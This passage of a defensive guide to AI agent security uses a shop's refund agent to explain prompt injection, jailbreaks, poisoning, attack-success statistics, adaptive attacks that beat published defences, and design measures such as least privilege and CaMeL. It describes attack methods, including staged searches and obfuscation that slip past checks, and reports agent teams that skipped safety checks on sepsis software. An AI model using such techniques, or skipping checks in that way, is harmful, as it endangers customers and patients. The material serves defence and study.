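| Misuse | Gets a model to do what its provider forbids | A visitor uses the shop's agent to write phishing emails |

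Prompt injection can fall under several of these rows because it is a way of delivering an attack and can serve different goals. Cisco, the network equipment company, summarises the goals in NIST's taxonomy as breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity, compromising privacy and enabling misuse. An instruction hidden on a receipt could stop the refund agent working, redirect a payment or expose a record. Such an injection is indirect, unlike one that the attacker types in.

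In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model break its designer's rules, usually to get content harmful to the public. Prompt injection more often harms a particular user or company. A shop that uses a model therefore cares much more about injection, while the model's developer has to test for both.

A poisoned model can behave normally until it meets an input that the attacker chose in advance, so testers who only send messages to the finished agent may never notice the poisoning. Slides by Vassilev put the share of training data that must be poisoned at about 0.001%, or ten examples in a million. An assessor therefore has to test the agent and also ask where the training data came from and who could have altered it.

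### Attack trees and effort

An attack tree shows the routes to an attacker's goal. It looks like a fault tree, and the security researcher Bruce Schneier popularised it in 1999. The arithmetic differs because an attacker chooses a route on purpose. At an AND gate the attacker must pay for every step, so the costs add up. At an OR gate the attacker takes the cheapest branch:

$$C_{\text{AND}} = \sum_i C_i, \qquad C_{\text{OR}} = \min_i C_i .$$

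Suppose a thief wants another customer's record and has three ways to get it, with invented costs. Tricking the model would take 200 dollars' worth of effort, and getting the resulting email past the checking program would take another 3,000, for a total of 3,200. Bribing an employee would cost 2,000 dollars, and breaking into the database 20,000. The cost of the attack is that of the cheapest route, 2,000 dollars. A better checking program would not raise it until the shop had dealt with bribery.

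The costs in an attack tree are usually guesses, and they can fall suddenly, because the first thief to find a trick may spend weeks on it and then post it online for free. The tree also includes only the routes that somebody thought of.

Many assessors rate effort in points instead of money. The car industry's ISO/SAE 21434 includes an example scheme that adds up points for its five factors. For two attacks on the shop, it might give:

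| Factor | Hidden instructions on a receipt | Theft of the shop's payment keys |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Inside knowledge | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
| Opportunity for access | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **34** |

A total of 13 or less means that the attack is highly feasible, and 25 or more means that its feasibility is very low. The shop should test the receipts first.

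AI makes these ratings go out of date. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes using AI coding assistants to attack three recent defences. The assistants worked out how each defence operated and raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. An attack that needed an expert when the shop did its rating may now need only a subscription to an AI assistant, so the expertise row is worth reviewing each time a stronger assistant comes out.

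### What a severity score leaves out

A software flaw tracked as CVE-2025-32711, or "EchoLeak", affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. It showed that indirect injection could extract data without the user doing anything, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of such flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 uses a formula, while version 4.0, published in 2023, looks scores up in a table. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, the formula is

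$$6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)] + 8.22 \times V \times K \times P \times U,$$

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. $C$, $I$ and $A$ measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four numbers are higher when an attack is easier. They cover where the attacker must be ($V$), how complex the attack is ($K$), what privileges it needs ($P$) and whether a user has to help ($U$).

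Suppose anyone can email the refund agent a receipt that makes it reveal another customer's purchases. The loss of confidentiality scores 0.56, and the other two losses score 0. The attack works over the internet (0.85), is simple (0.77), and needs neither privileges (0.85) nor help from a user (0.85). The formula gives $3.60 + 3.89$, which rounds up to 7.5, a "high" severity. If the assessor decides that a customer account counts as a privilege, $P$ falls to 0.62 and the score falls to 6.5, a "medium" severity.

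Khlaaf notes that the literature considers such scores subjective, but objects more fundamentally that CVSS and a similar scheme, DREAD, rate single vulnerabilities and do not model the threats to a system's design. This is a serious limitation for the refund agent, whose main weakness is the combination of reading text from strangers with the ability to open customer records and send email. Even if the shop logged every successful malicious receipt as a separate flaw and blocked each one, the agent would still have this weakness.

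Severity also differs from likelihood. More than 100,000 software flaws had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, but the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. A team that fixed every flaw with a high score would therefore spend most of its time on flaws that nobody was exploiting. This average share is a poor guide to the risk of prompt injection in the refund agent, because many recorded flaws are in obscure software or are hard to reach, while any customer can try to fool the agent and might make money from it.

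### Why an attack success rate is not a failure probability

An attack success rate can count either single attempts or whole tasks. It measures how a system fared against particular testers, and better testers would have produced a higher rate with the same system. It therefore differs from the failure rate in an ordinary test, which rests on the assumption that requests arrive in a stable mix, whereas an attacker picks the input, tries again after a refusal and learns from the reply.

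Retrying alone has a large effect. If one attempt works with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

| Attempts | If 1% of attempts work | If 0.1% of attempts work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

This is the pass@k measure again, and it suits an attacker because failures cost little and one success may be enough.

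If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, by the rule of three. Testers who make 300 attempts have about a 74% chance of missing a weakness that works once in a thousand tries. An attacker who sends 3,000 messages would probably find it.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose testers send 100 different malicious receipts and measure an average success rate of 1%. If each receipt works one time in a hundred, the formula holds. If instead one receipt always works and the other 99 never do, resending a failed receipt is useless, but a thief who tries all 100 is certain to succeed and can then keep using the one that works. That receipt might also work against other shops whose agents use the same model.

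When the chance of success varies from one target to another, repeated attempts on a target are less likely on average to succeed than the formula predicts, because some targets resist almost indefinitely. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show this, according to figures VentureBeat took from the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, whereas independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would have reached practically 100%.

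The two figures would fit a set of targets in which 21% resisted every attempt and each attempt on the rest had a 23% chance of success. The real pattern is surely more complicated, but the example shows why nobody can calculate the 200-attempt figure from the single-attempt figure. Testers have to measure success at the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker learns from the system's responses. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that attacks built from fixed templates had confirmed success rates of 0.2% or less in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, in which an attacking model rewrote its prompt after each refusal. These usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, so further attempts added little. Testing with fixed templates alone, even 50,000 times,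 would therefore have made the models look much safer than testing with three adaptive attempts.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. The largest demonstration of why such attacks matter is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original published evaluations. The researchers attacked them using gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition among more than 500 human testers.

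| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every test of Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

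The defenses let through far fewer fixed attacks. On the standard attacks in a benchmark for agents, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought all three defenses were excellent.

The MELON results also give a rough measure of how much secrecy helps a defence. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Hiding the design helped somewhat, but the defence was weak even against an attacker who knew nothing about it.

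People were still better attackers than software. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, since several hundred people can produce many more ideas than one program, but systems on the internet also face many attackers. The team recommends that companies use human testers and tell them about every defence in the system.

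The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because each was tested on its own benchmark against the attack that the researchers thought most likely to beat it. They also don't prove that every defence must fail, because all 12 rely on a model to recognise or resist malicious text, and none works by restricting what an agent can do. The evidence against defences of this kind is strong, though. Nasr and colleagues, whose paper was published at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference, checked the successful attacks by hand. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported attacks that beat eight defences for agents, with success rates above 50%.

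Checking by hand was necessary because a message that fools the system under test may also fool an automated grader. With the refund agent, testers can avoid much of this difficulty by checking the payment and email logs to see whether the money moved.

Nasr and colleagues say filters still have some use because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. But many successful attacks contained nothing obviously malicious, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless messages. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

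### How large a budget to assume

One could object that Nasr and colleagues overstate practical risk because they gave their attackers a large amount of computing power. Few thieves would pay for that much computing power to steal a 100-dollar refund. The finding that attackers exploit only 1.4% of recorded flaws supports this objection, since it suggests that they ignore most weaknesses.

The paper assesses whether a defence works, not how much trouble it causes an attacker. Security researchers normally assume a capable opponent, so that a defence doesn't pass a test just because the tester made little effort. The paper accepts that some protection legitimately depends on how hard it is to break, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can perform, and a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware offers no comparable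 guarantee.

This is a good answer for anyone who wants to claim that a defence is robust. It does not settle whether a small shop should worry, because that depends on what the thief pays and gains. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a success costs $c/p$ on average. An attack that gains $G$ is then profitable whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{G}.$$

Suppose each attempt to steal money through an AI agent costs the thief ten cents. If the agent can pay out at most 100 dollars, the attack is profitable when more than 1 attempt in 1,000 works. If it can pay out 5,000 dollars, the threshold falls to 1 in 50,000. Limiting the payout therefore discourages thieves at success rates that would otherwise be profitable. This calculation doesn't apply to attackers who want something other than money, such as a former partner's address.

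The objection also weakens as attacks become easier. AI4I's adaptive attacks needed only a few tries, and coding assistants can now do work that used to take a specialist. The shop cannot count on noticing a long series of attempts, because a thief with access to the same model can practise elsewhere and send the shop only the final version.

A sensible report gives results for more than one attack budget. The shop might test what a customer can achieve in an afternoon with ten messages, and what skilled testers can achieve in two weeks with full knowledge of the system. If only the testers succeed, the shop knows roughly how much effort a successful attack takes, but if the customer also succeeds, the size of the larger budget hardly matters.

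### Proofs for small changes

As Nasr and colleagues point out, an experiment cannot prove that a defence is robust. It can show at most that determined testers failed to break it. For a narrow class of attacks, a mathematical proof is possible. This proof, called certified robustness, shows that no change to an input below a stated size will alter the system's answer.

The best-known method for large models is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). To classify a photograph, for example, the method makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the original photograph changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies still mostly overlaps the old one, so each answer's share of the vote can change only slightly.

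Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the share of the vote for the winning answer and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. The winner stays the same for every change to the photograph smaller than the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right].$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

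Suppose the shop uses such a classifier to detect forged receipts, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$. For one receipt, 90% of the noisy copies come out as "forged" and 10% as "genuine". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is $-1.28$,

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64 .$$

The certificate guarantees that no change with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can make the classifier call this receipt genuine. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so a change of length 0.64 spread evenly across them alters each by about 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A thief who prints a different total on the receipt changes the photograph far more than that, so the certificate does not cover this attack.

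The guarantee has other limits. It means that the answer will stay the same, but that answer may still be wrong. The radius is also limited because the program estimates the vote shares from a sample. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8 times $\sigma$. More noise gives a larger radius but hides details that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images.

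Prompt injection falls almost entirely outside this class of attacks. Text versions of smoothing can certify an answer against, for example, a few replaced words, but a thief who writes the whole message can change every word. For the refund agent, certification could at most provide evidence about a small component such as the forgery detector, and the rest of the evidence has to come from attack tests.

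### What developers report about leading models

Developers of the leading models now publish attack results in their system cards, and these results show progress. According to Anthropic's June 2026 card, as quoted by the consulting agency Digital Applied (2026), adaptive prompt-injection attacks during coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The testers allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

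An attack success rate such as 0.41% can be a share of scenarios or a share of single attempts. If attackers succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios within 200 attempts, the model resisted them in more than 99% of scenarios. If 0.41% of single attempts worked, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. Comparing two system cards therefore requires knowing which rate each developer reported.

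How well a system resists attack depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that in the February tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. In the graphical interface, attackers succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. A shop could learn little from the coding result alone about how well an agent that works through web pages would resist attack.

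OpenAI's results show a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the September model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol had resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which means indirect injections succeeded at 287 times the rate of direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in August.

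The indirect figure matters for an agent that reads receipts from strangers. A failure rate of 2.87% means that about 1 malicious document in 35 succeeds. If malicious receipts were as hard to resist as OpenAI's test documents and attempts were independent, a thief who submitted 100 of them would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the shop needs to test the agent with its own tools and instructions.

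Results also depend on who does the attacking. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. The company says this is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them. Even so, developers can check a reported attack for themselves, whereas a test that finds no successful attacks may have missed some.

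Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that testers found no jailbreaks of critical severity. How reassuring this is depends on how hard they looked. Anthropic released a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. Its system card has a separate section on prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Reporting the shop's own result

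A usable report names the version tested, the safeguards that were switched on, the testers' knowledge and the number of attempts. It also says what the worst success achieved. For the refund agent, it might read like this, with invented results:

| | Ten attempts per scenario | 200 attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' knowledge | The agent's replies only | The agent's instructions and the checking program |
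| Scenarios in which the agent attempted a forbidden payment | 3 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Scenarios in which a payment went through | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Largest payment to an attacker | None | 100 dollars |
| Other customers' records exposed | None | None |

The rows for attempts and completed payments show the agent's weakness separately from the protection around it. The attacks led the agent to attempt payments in 14 scenarios, and the checking program stopped all but two of those payments. A single success rate would have combined the agent's weakness with the protection, and the shop could not have used it to decide where to spend its money.

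The shop should also find out whether anyone noticed the attack. Khlaaf points out that a red-team exercise in cybersecurity tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack, while AI developers often use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. If the testers sent 10,000 malicious receipts and the staff saw nothing unusual, the report should record that as a separate failure.

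The perfect result in the row of exposed records cannot confirm the shop's limit of one record per outsider, because that limit has to hold however many messages someone sends. Any test covers a finite number of attempts, and the next attacker may find a better method. The shop could be much more confident in the limit if the agent's tools could not open a second customer's record, whatever the model's output.

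## Design measures against errors and attacks

Some design measures, such as adding a second opinion or more training, make a system misbehave less often. Others, such as capping what a tool can pay, limit the damage when it does. Making misbehaviour rarer can greatly reduce the risk from errors, but it helps less against an attacker, who looks for the cases that remain. Limits on damage help against both errors and attacks, and their main drawback is that they also block some legitimate work.

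### Voting among several components

Redundancy means giving one job to several components, so that the system still works when one of them fails. Suppose three refund agents decide on every request, and a small program called the voter carries out whatever at least two of them choose. If each agent fails with probability $p$, the failures are independent and any two failures defeat the vote, the vote fails with probability

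$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3 .$$

If each agent met the shop's single-agent target of 2 bad actions in 10,000 requests, the vote would fail only 1.2 times in 10 million. That would meet the target for the whole system, 2 in 10 million, without a checking program. Voting helps only if each agent fails less than half the time. If each fails exactly half the time, the vote does too, and with worse agents the vote is less reliable than one agent alone.

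Copies of the same program contain the same faults, so engineers who wanted this gain in software had separate teams write several versions from one specification, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that use radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust.

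Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

About half the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one had checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared these faults, so copying or a common teacher probably doesn't explain them. Some inputs may be harder for everyone, and Knight and Leveson also suggested that debugging removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.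 They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that it is useless.

Even a small overlap removes most of the gain. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, assume that a fraction $\gamma$ of the best agent's failures has a shared cause, which defeats all three agents at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For three equally good agents, the vote then fails with a probability of about

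$$\gamma p + 3(1-\gamma)^2p^2 .$$

| Share of failures with a common cause | Failures of the vote in 10 million requests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 21 |
| 10% | 201 |
| 100% | 2,000 |

If 1% of failures have a common cause, the vote misses the shop's target by a factor of ten. Testers could hardly rule out such a small overlap, because they would have to observe joint failures, which almost never happen. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software needs.

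### Agents built on the same model

Language models' failures overlap far more than those of the students' programs did. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. For example, if each agent failed on 10% of its tasks, both would fail on 1% if their failures were independent, but on about 9.5% with a 90% overlap, which would make the second agent almost worthless as a safeguard.

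Some of this overlap may arise because the second agent works on what the first has produced. But sharing a model also contributes, since replacing one of the models with a different one reduced the overlap significantly. Choosing the different model from another company brought no further significant reduction. A different model is therefore a better source for a second opinion, but a different supplier does not guarantee that the opinion is independent.

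Voting among different models has a different problem, because the models are seldom equally good. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. On the seven substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed 7 of 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once. Voting therefore protected the system against its worst model, but using the best model alone would have worked at least as well. Nine substances are too few to settle whether voting or the best model alone is better, but voting does carry the risk that two mediocre models outvote a good one.

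The voter can also fail. If it fails with probability $v$ and the agents' joint failures defeat it with probability $\Phi$, the system fails with probability

$$v + (1-v)\Phi ,$$

which is never less than $v$, however many agents vote. In the chemicals example, a voter that failed 5% of the time would erase most of the advantage over the middle model. The refund agent's voter could be a few lines of ordinary code that compare amounts and account numbers. A voter that has to judge whether two emails mean the same thing would probably need a language model, with a failure rate of its own.

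Two components are enough if the system can stop safely when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on different processors and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. The crew can still fly and land the aircraft without that system. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Similarly, the refund agent could pass a request to staff whenever two models disagree about it. This catches a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that both make.

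The main objection to N-version programming used to be cost, since $N$ versions cost about $N$ times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. But versions written by one model would add little reliability if they share its mistakes. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) reports that when agents have the same model and prompt, their shared errors can outweigh any gain from combining their answers.

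### Teams that divide the work

Many companies use several agents to divide a job rather than to repeat it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that using more agents in this way can lead to less checking. They asked a single agent and a team of agents, made up of one manager and eight programmers, to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under 1,000 dollars. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

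With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. The gap did not always grow with capability, however. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

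The agents in a team tended to stay within their own assignments. On the sepsis task, they ran the finished program on real data less often, so they discovered fewer harmful results, and they repaired fewer of those they discovered. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on this task, but much less of it on the news task. The researchers call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders in a group are less likely to help in an emergency.

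Adding reviewers did not work reliably, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating what the whole system had to achieve for safety, and to make one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently. If the shop divides its agent into one that reads receipts, one that decides and one that writes emails, it should still make one of them responsible for checking the finished result and test the team as a whole.

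### An input that passes both agent and check

The shop's checking program is also a form of redundancy. It misses 1 bad action in 1,000, so it makes exposures of customer data a thousand times rarer. For a given input $x$, write $a(x)$ for the probability that the agent attempts a bad action and $m(x)$ for the probability that the check then misses it. The two risks of exposure are

$$\sum_x P(x)\,a(x)\,m(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x \in A} a(x)\,m(x).$$

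The sum, which measures error risk, can be as low as 2 in 10 million. But if even one message available to the attacker always fools the agent and always gets past the check, both probabilities are 1 for that message. The maximum, which measures attack risk, is then also 1, and the thousandfold gain is lost.

A thief may also need fewer attempts to find a working message than the small product of the probabilities suggests. Suppose 1 malicious message in 100 fools the agent, and 1 in 1,000 of the resulting emails gets past the check. A thief who tries complete messages at random needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success. A thief who can tell which stage stopped an attempt can solve one problem at a time. About 300 attempts should produce a message that fools the agent, and about 3,000 variations on it should produce an email that the check misses. One variation might tell the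 agent to spell the address backwards, so that a rule searching for customers' addresses finds nothing.

A second barrier is still worth having because it adds to the attacker's work and stops careless attempts. The shop can make the attacker's search harder by giving the same reply whichever stage refuses. However, it cannot calculate its attack risk by multiplying the two stages' failure rates.

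### Limits on what the agent can do

A component has least privilege when it holds only the permissions its job requires. The shop could give the refund agent a temporary key for each conversation that opens only the logged-in customer's orders, rather than a key that opens every order in the database. The database would then reject any request for another customer's order, whether the agent was following a hidden instruction or had mistyped an order number. This protection holds however many messages an outsider sends, as the shop's limit of one exposed record per outsider requires.

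Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account (an account used by a program instead of a person). The restrictions have to be enforced by permissions and separate checks that the agent cannot override. If the shop writes "never pay more than 100 dollars" in the agent's instructions, the model will probably comply, but a payment tool that rejects larger amounts enforces the limit even if the model doesn't.

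Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, says designers should assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. The post also passes on a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from a person, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a customer's receipt should therefore be able to do only what the customer could do on the shop's website. Customers cannot approve their own refunds, so the agent could only file a request, and ordinary code would have to decide whether to pay it.

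Restricting access with a temporary key makes the system less useful. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this drawback for safeguards in general. A customer who wants to return a gift, for example, needs an order that belongs to somebody else, and the key does not give access to it. Staff have to deal with such cases, or the shop has to write and test an exception.

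**Confirmation.** The agent can also ask a person to approve irreversible actions. If staff spent two minutes on each of the shop's 500,000 requests a year, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly nine full-time jobs, and there would be little point in having the agent. If only refunds above 100 dollars needed approval, and these were 2% of requests, the work would fall to about 330 hours. Approval can still fail, since even well-supported operators miss about 1 demand in 100 by HSE's figures, and an attacker may try to fool the person. The approval screen should therefore show the amount and recipient that the payment tool will use, not the agent's description of the payment.

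Rollback restores an earlier state after a mistake or an attack. It limits the damage from failures but doesn't prevent them. Jason Lemkin recovered his deleted database in the Replit incident because an earlier copy still existed. The agent must not have permission to delete the copies, or one bad command could destroy them along with the database. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. For example, the shop might hold each refund for a day before sending the money. This only helps if somebody notices the problem within that day, and it makes honest customers wait. The shop cannot recall an email once a stranger has read it, so it should put most of its preventive effort into emails.

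**A simple override.** A small component that engineers fully understand can supervise a large one that they do not, by blocking any of its commands that break a fixed rule. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, recommends safeguards that block unsafe commands during operation, including some built into the hardware. The survey points out that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure of perception. A safeguard that checks the resulting command works the same way in both cases.

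An override needs a rule that simple code can check. The payment tool can check whether a refund exceeds 100 dollars, but not whether the customer deserves it. The override also needs a safe alternative to the blocked command. The shop can always refer a request to staff, but a car in the fast lane cannot safely stop. Limits on single actions do little about repetition. A thief with 300 accounts could collect 30,000 dollars in payments of 100. A limit on the daily total would help, but the shop handles about 1,370 requests a day. If the average refund is 40 dollars, the limit has to be at least 55,000 dollars to allow ordinary refunds, and a thief who spread the thefts over many days could go unnoticed within the normal daily variation.

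### Separating instructions from data

Databases once had a problem that looks much like prompt injection. Many programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a programmer pastes text from a web form into such a command, a visitor can type SQL into the form and the database will execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. According to David C, such attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

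David C argues that prompt injection differs because a language model reads trusted and untrusted text as one stream, so there is no equivalent separation to enforce. Developers can mark the untrusted text, train the model to give it less weight or try to detect attacks, but all these methods add a distinction that the technology lacks. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders may always be able to trick it into misusing its privileges. David C recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

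This is a convincing account of a single model reading a single stream of text. It does not rule out a separation elsewhere in the system, and David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on such designs. Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, describes a system called CaMeL, which divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

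1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program with all the steps.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is conventional code, runs the program. It labels every value with its origin and with who may see it, and checks these labels against written policies before each use of a tool.

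Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address given in some meeting notes. Hidden text in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the program was complete before either model read the notes, but it could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The interpreter would then block the email or ask the user, because the report is not allowed to go to that address.

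CaMeL's guarantee covers the steps of the program and the flow of data into tools, and its strength depends on the policies. It does not cover whether what the quarantined model extracts is true, so if a user asks only for a summary, hidden text can still make the summary false. CaMeL also does little about errors that occur without an attack, since either model can misinterpret its input.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents with tools, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some losses are hard to avoid with this design. For a request such as "do what my accountant's email asks", a model can't plan the steps without reading the email, but the design must keep the email's content from determining the steps. Somebody also has to write the policies, and users may get used to approving exceptions without reading them.

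The refund agent needs a stricter version of CaMeL, because CaMeL is designed for trusted users and the shop cannot trust its customers. The shop could write a single program for all refunds. The program would find the order under the customer's login, have a quarantined model read the date and total from the receipt, compare both with the order, and refund the card originally used. A hidden instruction could change the date or the total but not redirect the payment. The agent would be much less flexible, but most refunds follow the same few steps.

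### Training on known errors and attacks

Developers can also collect cases where a model failed, add the correct responses and train the model further on them. The benefit is fairly easy to predict for errors. In the earlier example, if training cuts the rate of bad actions on blurred receipts from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and changes nothing else, the agent's overall rate falls from about 1.5 to about 0.6 in 10,000. Testers can confirm this with blurred receipts held out of training, but they must also look for new faults elsewhere.

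Against attacks, developers use adversarial training, which includes a search for hostile inputs. In its standard form, it looks for model weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in T(x)} L_\theta(x')\Big],$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of hostile changes to the input $x$ that the developers can generate during training, and $L_\theta$ is the loss. The model learns to resist the worst attack in $T$. A real attacker chooses from a different set, $A$, which includes tricks that nobody has invented yet, and the formula gives no guarantee about those.

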